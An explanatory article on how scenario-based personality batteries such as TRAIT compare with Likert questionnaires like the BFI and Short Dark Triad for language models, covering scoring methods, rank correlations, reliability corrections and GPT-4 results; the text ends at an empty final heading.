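# Scenario-based trait scores and Likert questionnaire scores in language models: how far they agree

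## Rating questionnaires and scenario batteries for language models

A personality test for a language model uses the model's answers to a set of items to score it on several traits. Researchers use two main formats. In a rating questionnaire, the model rates how much it agrees with statements about itself, such as "is talkative", on a Likert scale of graded answers, usually from 1 to 5, so its trait score is a self-rating. In a scenario battery, the model reads descriptions of situations and picks one of several actions for each. Its score for a trait is the share of situations in which it picks an action that expresses a high level of that trait.

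Both formats come from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes with standardized tests. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, use "personality" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's output and make no claim about an inner state behind it. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, take a similar view, on which calling someone assertive need mean only that they often speak in a commanding tone. On this view, a self-rating and a scenario score should measure the same pattern.

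### The traits

Lee and colleagues worked with the two frameworks they found most widely used in psychology, the Big Five and the Dark Triad. The Big Five are five broad dimensions of personality. The Dark Triad is three socially aversive traits, which psychologists measure in the general population as well as in clinics. The Big Five descriptions below follow UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a reference page for researchers, and the Dark Triad descriptions follow the list of facets in Lee and colleagues' paper.

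| Trait | A high level means | A statement that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | originality, curiosity, ingenuity | "Is original, comes up with new ideas" |
| Conscientiousness | orderliness, responsibility, dependability | "Perseveres until the task is finished" |
| Extraversion | talkativeness, assertiveness, energy | "Is outgoing, sociable" |
| Agreeableness | good nature, cooperation, trust | "Is helpful and unselfish with others" |
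| Neuroticism | being easily upset; the opposite of emotional stability | "Worries a lot" |
| Machiavellianism | a cynical view of people, little regard for morality, strategic manipulation | "Most people can be manipulated" |
| Narcissism | grandiosity, entitlement, a wish to dominate | "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" |
| Psychopathy | impulsiveness and thrill-seeking, with little empathy or anxiety | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" |

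### Scoring the questionnaires

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...". The respondent rates each phrase from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Extraversion and neuroticism have eight phrases each, agreeableness and conscientiousness have nine each, and openness has ten.

*The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) describes how the phrases were developed. Expert judges went through 300 adjectives and kept those that clearly belonged to one Big Five trait and no other. Statistical analysis of how observers describe people then narrowed the list to about 100. Because a single adjective often has several meanings, the developers expanded the adjectives into phrases such as "Is outgoing, sociable", which adds a synonym to the original adjective.

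Some phrases describe the low end of a trait. Agreeing with "is reserved" counts against extraversion, so the scorer reverses the answer before adding it in. An answer *r* becomes 6 − *r*, so 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. In the scoring key of the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, three of the eight extraversion phrases are reversed: "is reserved", "tends to be quiet" and "is sometimes shy, inhibited". Someone who answers 4 to the five direct phrases and 2 to the three reversed ones gets 5 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 32 out of 40, an average of 4.

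Reversal also guards against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A respondent who answers 5 to everything gets the maximum on each direct phrase and the minimum on each reversed one, which would average to the midpoint of 3 if there were equal numbers of both. The BFI is not quite balanced. Soto and John count five direct phrases and three or four reversed ones for most traits, but eight and two for openness, because ordinary language has many more adjectives for high than for low levels of intellectual and creative interest. Answering 5 to everything therefore gives a score of 3.5 on extraversion and 4.2 on openness.

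The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) has 27 statements, nine for each trait, on the same five-point scale. PsyToolkit's *Short Dark Triad*, an online version of the test, scores each trait as the mean of its nine answers after reversal, so each score lies between 1 and 5. Five statements are reverse-scored, three for narcissism (such as "I am an average person") and two for psychopathy. Machiavellianism has none, so a respondent who strongly agrees with every statement gets the maximum score of 5 on that trait.

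Lee and colleagues wrote three prompts for presenting such statements to a language model. The first presents "You are talkative" as a statement about the model and offers five answers, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The second describes a person and has the model rate how much that person is like it. The third has the model answer with only a number, from 1 for agreement to 5 for disagreement. This is the reverse of the scale used with people, so scorers have to reverse the answers.

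### Situational judgment tests

Scenario batteries descend from the situational judgment test, which employers use to select staff. According to Freudenstein et al., an item typically describes a situation at work and several responses, and test-takers pick the one closest to how they would, or should, behave. The two instructions can lead to different answers, because a candidate may know that they should report a colleague's mistake but also that they would keep quiet.

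The wording varies further for language models, because the person in the situation need not be the model. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the format with the question "What would you do?" and counts TRAIT, the battery that Lee and colleagues built, as a collection of 8,000 such tests. But the typical TRAIT item reads like a message from a user who wants advice, as the benchmark description in *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) shows. In an extraversion item that *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces, the user wonders how to approach someone called Giana and restart a conversation. The two high-extraversion options are to stride over with a big smile and offer a high five, or to greet her confidently and bring up a project she is passionate about. The two low options are to approach calmly and ask whether she would like company, or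 to join her quietly and let the conversation flow.

In *Measure what Matters* (2025), the prompt instead gives the model a persona, such as Officer Eleanor Hagedorn, and the model is meant to choose as she would. The battery covers the six traits of the HEXACO personality model, which is related to the Big Five but adds honesty-humility.

Strictly speaking, a TRAIT score measures what a model recommends to other people. An outgoing person can sensibly advise a shy friend to go slowly without being introverted. But giving advice is a large part of what a chatbot does, and a habit of recommending the quiet option is a real pattern in its behavior. Ye and colleagues describe the same approach in research on values, where Ren and colleagues rewrote self-report statements as advice-seeking questions to get closer to how people use these systems.

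### How Lee and colleagues built TRAIT

Lee and colleagues first posted the paper on TRAIT (Trait of AI Testbench) in 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the *Findings* of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The battery is useful for comparing the two formats because they developed its scenarios from the 71 statements in two rating questionnaires, the BFI (44 statements) and the SD-3 (27).

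Lee and colleagues first expanded those statements because a short phrase can be ambiguous. They point out that "talkative" can refer to how much a person says or to how readily that person starts a conversation. They therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write out many characteristics of people high or low in each trait. The prompt allowed both socially appropriate and inappropriate characteristics. This produced 1,600 personality descriptions, 200 for each of the eight traits.

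Lee and colleagues then took circumstances for each description from ATOMIC10×, a commonsense knowledge graph, which is a database that links everyday events to their likely consequences. Its 6.45 million entries have the form "X and Y argue, so X wants to avoid Y". The researchers drew 20 entries at random for each description, and GPT-4 selected the five most relevant. GPT-4 then wrote a first-person situation and a question based on each selected entry, producing 8,000 situations for the 1,600 descriptions.

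Finally, GPT-4 wrote four options for each question. It was instructed to keep each option under 15 words, make all four entirely different, and write two that a person high in the trait might choose and two that a person low in it might.

One example in the paper, condensed for print, shows the whole path. It starts from "I'm outgoing and sociable", which is item 36 of the BFI in the first person. GPT-4 developed this into the description "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones". The situation that followed concerns a user who takes walks to clear the mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. What should the user do? The options are:

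- A. "Start solo walks."
- B. "Maintain social walks."
- C. "Start a new quiet, solitary hobby."
- D. "Invite a new friend to join a mindfulness class together."

Options B and D express high extraversion, and A and C express low extraversion. The item is clearly related to the BFI phrase but also clearly differs from it. This user walks to find some peace, so "start solo walks" may be the better advice whatever the adviser's temperament.

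Other descriptions are further from their source. One of those for extraversion is "Over-enthusiasm can overshadow more realistic or cautious approaches", which is hardly a statement about oneself. Its five situations involve a fashionable show on the night before a deadline, a weekend dating event, a petition that might upset influential people, a recycling campaign at the office, and a gathering where the user could talk at length about personal achievements. When GPT-4 itself took the test, it chose a high-extraversion option only for the dating event. For the show, it recommended staying at home to work on the project. TRAIT counts that as low extraversion, though it could equally indicate high conscientiousness. The judges behind the BFI removed adjectives that fit two traits in this way, but it is much harder to make a situation with any detail reflect only one trait.

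### Checking the items

Lee and colleagues had two raters check a sample of 200 items, 2.5 percent of the battery. They call the raters psychological professionals in the main text and graduate students with a background in psychology in the appendix. Each rater saw a situation, a question and one of the options, and judged whether the option expressed a high or a low level of the trait. The raters were right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

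That is good evidence that the labels are readable. It doesn't show whether the trait decides which option somebody chooses, since an option can be recognizably introverted and also plainly wiser, kinder or safer. Later work has tried to prevent this when writing scenarios. The instructions for scenario writers in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) forbid situations that signal the target trait, or in which one response is more ethical, implies greater competence or matches what most people would do. Lee and colleagues' prompts contain no such condition.

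Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier, T-Evaluator, on TRAIT's situations and options, then tested it on statements from the IPIP-NEO, a longer Big Five questionnaire not used to build TRAIT. T-Evaluator correctly judged whether a statement was high or low on a trait in about 93 percent of cases, and identified the right trait out of five in about 64 percent, where chance is 20 percent. GPT-4 with ten worked examples did slightly better on the level and slightly worse on the trait. The distinction between high and low therefore carries over well from scenarios to statements, but identifying the trait is harder, even in statements that psychologists wrote.

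### From choices to a score

TRAIT's standard scoring does not rely on the model writing out an answer. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. Models often favor a letter for its position, so Lee and colleagues present every item twice. In one arrangement the options run high, low, high, low; in the other they run low, high, low, high. For each option they average the two probabilities, and the option with the highest average counts as the model's choice. The scenario score for a trait is then

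score = 100 × (number of situations in which the chosen option is a high one) ÷ (number of situations for that trait).

Suppose a model gives "maintain social walks" a probability of 0.40 as option A and "start solo walks" 0.25 as option B. When the two swap positions, social walks get 0.20 and solo walks get 0.45. The first arrangement alone would give a high choice. Averaged over both arrangements, social walks get 0.30 and solo walks get 0.35, so the item counts as low, provided neither of the other two options does better.

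Unlike self-ratings, scores under this rule can't be affected by acquiescence, because every item offers both ends of the trait and there is no statement to agree with. The rule also discards the strength of a preference. A model that leans very slightly toward the high option in every situation scores 100, the same as one that is certain each time. On a Likert scale, the slight leaning would produce 4s, or even 3s, throughout. Blind choice produces a TRAIT score of 50, since two of the four options are high.

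Some later studies score the battery differently. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, the model reasons in free text and names an option, which an automated extractor then identifies. The score is the proportion of high choices among valid responses, and the paper reports the proportion of valid responses separately.

### Base models and tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages, and a personality test can be run after any of them. Ye and colleagues describe pre-training as the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can only continue the text it receives. Alignment tuning then turns it into an assistant. This commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. In preference tuning, which comes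 next, people or other models mark which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a learned reward, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs.

Lee and colleagues tested one model family at three stages of training: Llama2-7B, a base model from Meta; Tulu2-7B-SFT, which adds supervised fine-tuning; and Tulu2-7B-DPO, which then adds preference tuning. Scoring by letter probabilities made it possible to include the base model, which assigns some probability to each letter even though it was never trained to follow instructions.

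Any of these models can rate itself on the BFI's eight extraversion phrases, such as "is outgoing, sociable", and then give advice in the thousand extraversion scenarios derived from those phrases. The question is whether a model's questionnaire and scenario scores agree.

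## Four ways in which two tests can agree

Two tests of the same trait can agree in four ways:

- They give the same trait level. A model that scores 85 for openness on one test scores about 85 on the other.
- They give the same model ranking. The most open model on one test is the most open on the other, and so on down the list.
- They give the same order within one model. A model that rates itself more agreeable than extraverted also picks agreeable options more often than extraverted ones. Researchers can make the same comparison with single statements, by checking whether the statements a model endorses most strongly are those whose scenarios produce the most high choices.
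- They respond in the same way to a change. A prompt or a round of training that raises the self-rating also raises the scenario score, by a similar amount.

If the two scores were identical for every model, trait and prompt, the tests would agree in all four ways. Real scores agree only approximately, so the tests can agree in any one of these ways without agreeing in the others.

### Levels and rankings

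To compare levels, researchers need a common scale. TRAIT scores run from 0 to 100 and questionnaire averages from 1 to 5, so the usual conversion is

rescaled score = 100 × (average answer − 1) ÷ 4

This turns questionnaire scores of 1, 3 and 5 into 0, 50 and 100. Both scales then have the same range, but a given number doesn't mean quite the same thing on each. TRAIT's standard scoring doesn't count how strong a preference is, so a model with a mild but constant leaning toward the high end can get 75 on the questionnaire (all 4s, once reversed items are flipped) and 100 on TRAIT.

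For rankings, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated rankings give values around 0. (This version of the formula assumes that no two models tie.)

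The following scores for openness are invented.

| Model | Average answer (1–5) | Self-rating (0–100) | Rank | Scenario score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 90 | 1 | 82 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4.4 | 85 | 3 | 93 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 87.5 | 2 | 86 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4.3 | 82.5 | 4 | 91 | 2 | 4 |

The self-ratings average 86.25 and the scenario scores average 88, a difference of less than 2 points. But the squared rank differences sum to 18, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 108 ÷ 60 = −0.8. Someone who used the questionnaire to choose the most open model would pick A, which comes last on the scenario battery.

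If we put the same four scenario scores in the questionnaire's order (A 93, C 91, B 86, D 82) and subtract 40 from each, we get 53, 51, 46 and 42. The rankings now agree perfectly (ρ = 1), but the scenario scores average 48, 38 points below the self-ratings.

Real benchmarks can also agree broadly and still rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that a single dimension accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in accuracy across tasks and models. Yet two of the benchmarks, which both test how well models score software vulnerabilities, rank the same ten models quite differently, with some moving as many as five places.

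### Order within a model, and response to change

Two tests can also agree on the order of traits within each model but disagree completely on the order of models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model X scores 90 for agreeableness and 20 for neuroticism on the questionnaire, and model Y scores 85 and 25. On the scenario battery, X scores 80 and 35, and Y scores 88 and 30. Both models score far higher for agreeableness than for neuroticism on both tests. But X scores higher than Y for agreeableness on the questionnaire and lower on the battery, and the order for neuroticism also reverses.

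Pooling traits and models into one correlation can be misleading. The four pairs of scores in this example have a correlation of 0.98, but all of it comes from the gap between agreeableness and neuroticism, a gap that most chatbots probably show on any test.

Two tests can also agree in how their scores respond to a change in the model or its prompt, whether or not their levels agree. A persona prompt, which instructs a model to answer as someone with a given personality, might raise a model's extraversion from 60 to 90 on the questionnaire and from 20 to 50 on the battery. Both scores rise by 30 points, though they stay 40 points apart. Conversely, a model might score 60 on both tests before a round of training, and afterwards 60 on the questionnaire and 30 on the battery. A researcher who compared only the levels before training would expect the two tests to be interchangeable.

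### How well the two formats agree in people

Psychologists have measured ranking agreement in people, using situational judgment tests that target one trait at a time. They mostly report Pearson's correlation, *r*, which uses the scores instead of the ranks but also runs from −1 to 1.

*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to TRAIT in method. The researchers had GPT-4 write eight situations for each of five facets, which are narrower components of the Big Five traits. Each situation had two options that score high and two that score low, as in TRAIT. When 443 adults took this test and a standard questionnaire for the same facets, the correlations between the two ranged from .36 to .68, with an average of .53.

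Tests written by people do about as well. Li and colleagues took their facets from the test in *Situational Judgment Tests as an Alternative Measure for Personality Assessment* (Mussel, Gatzka and Hewig, 2018), whose scores correlate between .41 and .70 with questionnaire scores. Schaepers, Freudenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity*, gave a half-length version of that test to 158 people and found an average correlation of .45 with self-ratings. The correlation with ratings by someone who knew the person was lower, at .21. The researchers also gave participants a parallel version without the situations, which left only the question "What would you do?" and the options. Its average correlation with self-ratings was .46, so the options alone were enough to produce the agreement.

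Oostrom, de Vries and de Wit (2019), in *Development and validation of a HEXACO situational judgment test*, found correlations of .34 to .78 among 72 working people and .30 to .64 among 110 employees of an accountancy firm. Among 157 applicants to the Dutch military, the range was .10 to .53, but the two lowest values were for traits that the military's questionnaire defines differently. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the format agrees with questionnaires, because the researchers developed the test by repeatedly keeping the items that correlated best with the intended questionnaire trait and rewriting or replacing the rest. Li and colleagues did not select items this way, and neither did Lee and colleagues when they built TRAIT.

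Agreement also depends on how closely the two tests match in scope. Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, wrote scenarios for dependability, one facet of conscientiousness. In two samples, of 546 and 387 people, scores on these scenarios correlated .46 and .57 with self-rated dependability, but only .33 and .44 with the BFI's broader conscientiousness scale. TRAIT and the BFI both aim at the broad traits, so differences in scope shouldn't lower their agreement much.

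A reasonable human yardstick is therefore a correlation of about .5, and anything from .35 to .7 is normal. Oostrom and colleagues note that even two personality questionnaires for the same trait correlate below .50 on average. The yardstick applies only to rankings, because a correlation doesn't change if everybody scores 20 points lower on one of the tests.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

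Some of the disagreement is just noise. A test's reliability is the correlation it would have with an equivalent version of itself, and an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were free of noise:

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

In Li and colleagues' data, the correlation for compliance, a facet of agreeableness, was .36. The reliabilities were .57 for the scenarios and .58 for the questionnaire, and correcting for them gives .36 ÷ √(.57 × .58) = .63. The same correction raises the average across all five facets from .53 to about .71. Noise therefore explains a good part of why the correlations in people fall short of 1, but the two formats would still rank people somewhat differently without it.

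The answer depends on how one estimates reliability. The figures above measure internal consistency, which is how strongly the items within a test correlate with each other. For openness to ideas, the scenarios had an internal consistency of .70, but when 80 people retook the test two weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at .41. The corrected correlation for that facet is .62 if .70 is used as the reliability estimate and .81 if .41 is used.

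For language models the two estimates can be even further apart. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had each model rate 240 statements about typical chatbot behavior, 30 times each, and grouped the answers into five traits. Scores from half of the runs correlated at least .965 with scores from the other half, so by that measure there is hardly any noise to correct for. But Contreras also gave the models the BFI, and the internal consistency of its extraversion scale was only .17, because the models tended to agree with direct and reversed phrases alike. With a reliability of .17, the highest correlation to expect, even with a perfect scenario battery, is √.17, or about .41. Contreras therefore scored extraversion from the direct phrases alone, which raised the internal consistency to .93 but removed the protection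 against acquiescence that the reversed phrases provide.

The correction can only enlarge an existing correlation. Contreras compared models' self-ratings with people's ratings of what the models wrote. The correction raised the correlation for verbosity from .40 to .71 and moved the one for guardedness, a tendency toward caution and refusal, from −.14 to −.18. It also enlarges any sampling error in the original correlation by the same proportion.

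### Telling one trait from another

A high correlation between two tests of agreeableness is weak evidence that they measure agreeableness in particular, because some models may pick the nicer-looking answer more consistently than others, on every trait and in both formats. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

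The matrix below uses three of Li and colleagues' five facets. Gregariousness belongs to extraversion. S stands for the scenario test and Q for the questionnaire. Values in parentheses are reliabilities, and values in bold compare the same facet across the two formats.

| | S gregariousness | S openness | S compliance | Q gregariousness | Q openness | Q compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S gregariousness | (.84) | | | | | |
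| S openness | .39 | (.70) | | | | |
| S compliance | .33 | .44 | (.57) | | | |
| Q gregariousness | **.67** | .46 | .39 | (.88) | | |
| Q openness | .57 | **.48** | .39 | .60 | (.85) | |
| Q compliance | .32 | .16 | **.36** | .36 | .29 | (.58) |

Campbell and Fiske had four criteria:

1. The correlations in bold should be clearly above zero and reasonably large. This is convergent validity.
2. Each should be higher than the other values in its row and column that compare a scenario score with a questionnaire score.
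3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between that trait and other traits measured in the same format.
4. The traits should relate to each other in a similar pattern whatever the format.

The correlation between the two tests is clearly above zero for all three facets, but only gregariousness meets the second and third criteria. Its correlation of .67 is higher than every value it is compared with, the closest being the .60 between gregariousness and openness within the questionnaire. Openness does not meet the second criterion because people's questionnaire scores for openness correlate more strongly with their scenario scores for gregariousness (.57) than with those for openness (.48). Compliance does not meet it either, because its scenario scores correlate .39 with the questionnaire scores for each of the other two facets and only .36 with those for compliance. The fourth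 criterion is also not met, because openness and compliance are the most closely related pair in the scenarios but the least closely related pair in the questionnaire.

Of the two facets left out of the table, self-consciousness passes the second criterion and self-discipline fails it. So three of the five facets fail it in people, even though the study's average correlation was a respectable .53. Oostrom and colleagues had better results. Among their 72 participants, same-trait correlations averaged about .54, and the average correlation with the other traits never exceeded .15.

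### What a few models can show

Li and colleagues had 443 people. Studies of language models often have a dozen models or two, and a correlation across so few is a rough estimate. If two tests are unrelated, the correlation across *n* models has a standard error of about

1 ÷ √(n − 1)

and about 95 percent of results fall within two standard errors of zero. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.27 for its 15 models, in line with this formula. With 25 models, a true correlation of zero can easily appear as anything within about 0.40 of zero. With 8 models it can appear as anything within about 0.70. (For so few models the exact limits are a little narrower than the formula suggests.) In the invented example with four models, the −0.8 would mean very little. Four models have 24 possible orders, and 8 of them give a ρ of at least 0.8 in one direction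 or the other, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in three.

The same uncertainty applies when the tests do agree. If the true correlation were .5, as in people, a sample of 25 models would usually give a correlation between .13 and .75, and a sample of 8 would usually give one between −.3 and .9. A study of eight models that finds no correlation therefore hasn't shown that the two formats agree less in models than in people.

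Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true correlation of .40, assuming the models are independent of one another. The study used 25 models from 17 developers, and Contreras also compared rated statements with scenario items on these models. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so the effective number is smaller than 25.

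A multitrait-multimethod matrix is even more demanding, because it requires comparing many individual correlations. Contreras built one that correlated the five chatbot traits with the Big Five. The largest of the 25 correlations was .53, which would be notable on its own, but one or two values beyond .40 would be expected by chance among that many. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Contreras concludes that the matrix had "almost no resolving power" for single correlations.

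Comparisons within a single model avoid part of this problem, because their precision depends on the number of statements rather than the number of models. With the BFI's 44 statements, two unrelated tests would usually correlate between about −0.30 and 0.30. But the result applies only to that model.

### Models that score alike

Correlations also shrink when the models are too similar. A correlation compares the differences between models with the scatter around them, so if the models barely differ, the scatter dominates. Psychologists call this restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation in a varied group and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of one test's scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of the original spread, then the correlation to expect in the narrower group is

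*r* × u ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × u²)

Li and colleagues found a correlation of .53 in people. Even with equally good tests, it would fall to about .30 in a group with half the spread of scores, and to about .15 in a group with a quarter of the spread.

Chatbots are likely to form such a group on some traits, since their developers train them toward similar manners. In Contreras's study, all 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 for deference on the five-point scale, so they all rejected a deferential description of themselves. Persona prompts spread the scores out, which is one reason two rating questionnaires can correlate very highly when researchers assign models a wide range of personalities.

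Schaepers and colleagues point out that scores also vary less when each choice counts only as high or low, which may lower their correlations with other tests. TRAIT's standard scoring counts choices this way.

When scores are close together, small differences decide the ranking. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as judges of other models' answers. Their scores spanned 13.5 points on one benchmark and 60.4 on another. One model ranked 5th on the first and 19th on the second, though the paper attributes such shifts partly to the benchmarks measuring different things. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranks 12 models on how well they predict the effects of changes in companies. Its benchmark ranking correlated at .92 with a ranking based on real changes, but one model fell from 2nd on the benchmark to 5th on the real changes, where it was one of five models with almost the same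 score.

The invented openness scores are just as close together, with each model 2.5 points from the next. The BFI has ten openness phrases, so changing one answer by one point also moves the rescaled score by 2.5.

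## Trait levels on the two kinds of test

When Lee and colleagues published TRAIT, they compared it with two self-assessments, the BFI and Anthropic-Eval. Anthropic-Eval has 8,000 yes/no questions that a language model wrote. Each asks the model being tested whether it would say something like a given statement, such as one praising unorthodox ideas. Lee and colleagues gave all three tests to the same models with three different prompts, converted the Likert answers to the same range as the other scores, and plotted the averages for each trait.

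Lee and colleagues report that, for various traits and models, the two self-assessments (the BFI and Anthropic-Eval) disagree with each other as well as with TRAIT. This makes the result harder to interpret, because when the self-assessments give the same model different levels, there is no single self-rated level for a scenario score to match. If only TRAIT had differed, the scenarios would probably be the cause. The comparison was published only as a plot, so estimating the gaps requires combining the paper's printed TRAIT scores with questionnaire scores from other studies.

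### GPT-4 on TRAIT and on questionnaires

Two studies of models from the same period provide such scores. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested 443 adults, gave the BFI and the SD-3 to nine models. The prompt told each model that it was a helpful assistant and asked how far it agreed that a characteristic applied to it. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five models the BFI and four other questionnaires. They had GPT-4o reword the statements because the models might have seen the originals in training. They then presented the reworded statements in random order and repeated the test 100 times.

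The table compares these results for GPT-4 with its TRAIT scores. GPT-4 is a dated example, since Lee and colleagues tested a version from April 2024. The "14 tuned models" are the alignment-tuned models in their appendix. The last column gives human averages that Li, Huang and colleagues took from earlier research, covering about 3.4 million people for the BFI and 7,863 for the SD-3. All questionnaire scores use the 0–100 conversion.

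| Trait | TRAIT, GPT-4 | TRAIT, 14 tuned models | Questionnaire, GPT-4 (Li, Huang and colleagues) | Questionnaire, GPT-4 (Bhandari and colleagues) | Questionnaire, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 92.6 | 81.6 to 92.6 | 89.0 | 82.5 | 64.8 |
| Agreeableness | 85.5 | 66.7 to 86.7 | 89.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Openness | 58.4 | 49.3 to 70.4 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| Extraversion | 35.3 | 26.7 to 47.2 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 |
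| Neuroticism | 24.4 | 20.2 to 40.0 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| Machiavellianism | 11.0 | 7.3 to 29.9 | 36.0 | – | 49.0 |
| Narcissism | 7.5 | 3.5 to 24.8 | 44.5 | – | 49.3 |
| Psychopathy | 0.3 | 0.0 to 39.2 | 11.0 | – | 27.3 |

The name "GPT-4" covered several successive versions, so the columns may describe different ones. The TRAIT figures are averages over three prompts. GPT-4's scores differ by at most about 5 points between prompts on any trait, but GPT-3.5's neuroticism score is 24 with one prompt, 26 with another and 59 with the third.

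Only part of what the table appears to show holds up. It appears to show that assistants score high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and the dark traits in both formats, and that they score lower on extraversion and openness in scenarios than in questionnaires.

### Conscientiousness and agreeableness

GPT-4's scores on these traits agree well across the two formats. Its self-ratings are within about 11 points of its TRAIT scores, and all its scores are at least 75, above the human averages.

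The agreement is weaker for smaller models. GPT-3.5 scores 92.6 for conscientiousness on TRAIT, but ChatGPT, the product built on that model, scores only 55.5 on the questionnaire in Li, Huang and colleagues' data. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, scores 88.6 on TRAIT. Its questionnaire score is 61 in Li, Huang and colleagues' study and 95 in Bhandari and colleagues'. These two scores differ more from each other than either does from the TRAIT score.

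The low self-ratings seem to come from a habit of giving neutral answers. Li, Huang and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all averaged exactly 3 on extraversion with a spread of zero, so each of them answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every extraversion statement. Their answers on the other traits also cluster around 3. A person who answered this way would probably be declining to describe themselves, and we can learn little about any trait from the resulting score of 50.

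### Extraversion and openness

The gap between the two kinds of test is clearest for extraversion. All 14 tuned models chose the outgoing option in fewer than half of TRAIT's situations. GPT-4 scored 62.5 in both questionnaire studies, close to the human average and about 27 points above its TRAIT score. Llama 3 8B shows a similar gap, with 62.5 in Bhandari and colleagues' study and 34.6 on TRAIT. ChatGPT and Mistral 7B also score lower on TRAIT than on the BFI, but their BFI scores come from a string of neutral answers.

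Part of the gap may come from TRAIT's extraversion items. A sensible adviser will often pick the less outgoing option, as with the quiet walk and the show before a deadline, but there is no similar reason to disagree with the questionnaire item "is outgoing, sociable".

Whether models score lower on openness in scenarios than on questionnaires depends on the questionnaire study. GPT-4 scores 58.4 on TRAIT, close to its self-rating of 60 in Li, Huang and colleagues' study but far below the 85 in Bhandari and colleagues' study. All four models that TRAIT shares with Li, Huang and colleagues' study rate themselves within 8 points of their TRAIT scores, some above and some below. The two models it shares with Bhandari and colleagues' study rate themselves 15 and 27 points above their TRAIT scores. The claim that scenarios lower openness therefore rests on two models in one study.

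### Neuroticism and the dark traits

Tuned models score low for neuroticism on TRAIT, between 20 and 40. Their self-ratings are less consistent. In Li, Huang and colleagues' study, the nine models average 2.26 on the five-point scale, below the human average of 2.90. In Bhandari and colleagues' study, all five models score between 3.0 and 3.4 on the BFI, slightly above the human average.

The same five models score much lower for neuroticism on other questionnaires. Llama 3.1 8B scores 3.4 on the BFI, 1.9 on a 60-item version of the IPIP-NEO and 1.6 on the Mini-IPIP, which has only four statements per trait (60, 22.5 and 15 on the 0–100 scale). The highest and lowest scores are 45 points apart, which is more than the gap between GPT-4's TRAIT score for neuroticism and either of its self-ratings. Bhandari and colleagues found that neuroticism varied more between questionnaires than any other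 trait in four of their five models.

A questionnaire can give different trait levels when its statements are reworded. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the BFI-2 in three ways. For "I am a talkative and sociable person", the first version describes such a person and asks how similar the respondent is to them. The second asks whether "you are talkative and sociable" would be an accurate description. The third asks the respondent to fill a blank in the sentence with a word from "never" to "always". The models' answers were not consistent across the versions, so a gap between a self-rating and a scenario score may partly reflect the choice of wording.

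The dark traits do not fit the expected pattern well either. On TRAIT, GPT-4 chose the Machiavellian option in 11 percent of situations and the narcissistic one in 7.5 percent. On the SD-3, its Machiavellianism score is 2.44, against a human average of 2.96, and its narcissism score is 2.78, only a little below the human average of 2.97. Psychopathy is the only dark trait for which its scores are clearly low in both formats. The other three shared models also score higher on the SD-3 than on TRAIT for every dark trait.

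The content of the statements may explain some of this difference. A model could agree with "Most people can be manipulated" as a factual claim about people in general without ever recommending manipulation. TRAIT's items measure the advice a model gives, by offering a choice between manipulating someone and doing something else. A low scenario score is therefore compatible with a middling self-rating.

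### Vignettes that reverse the extraversion gap

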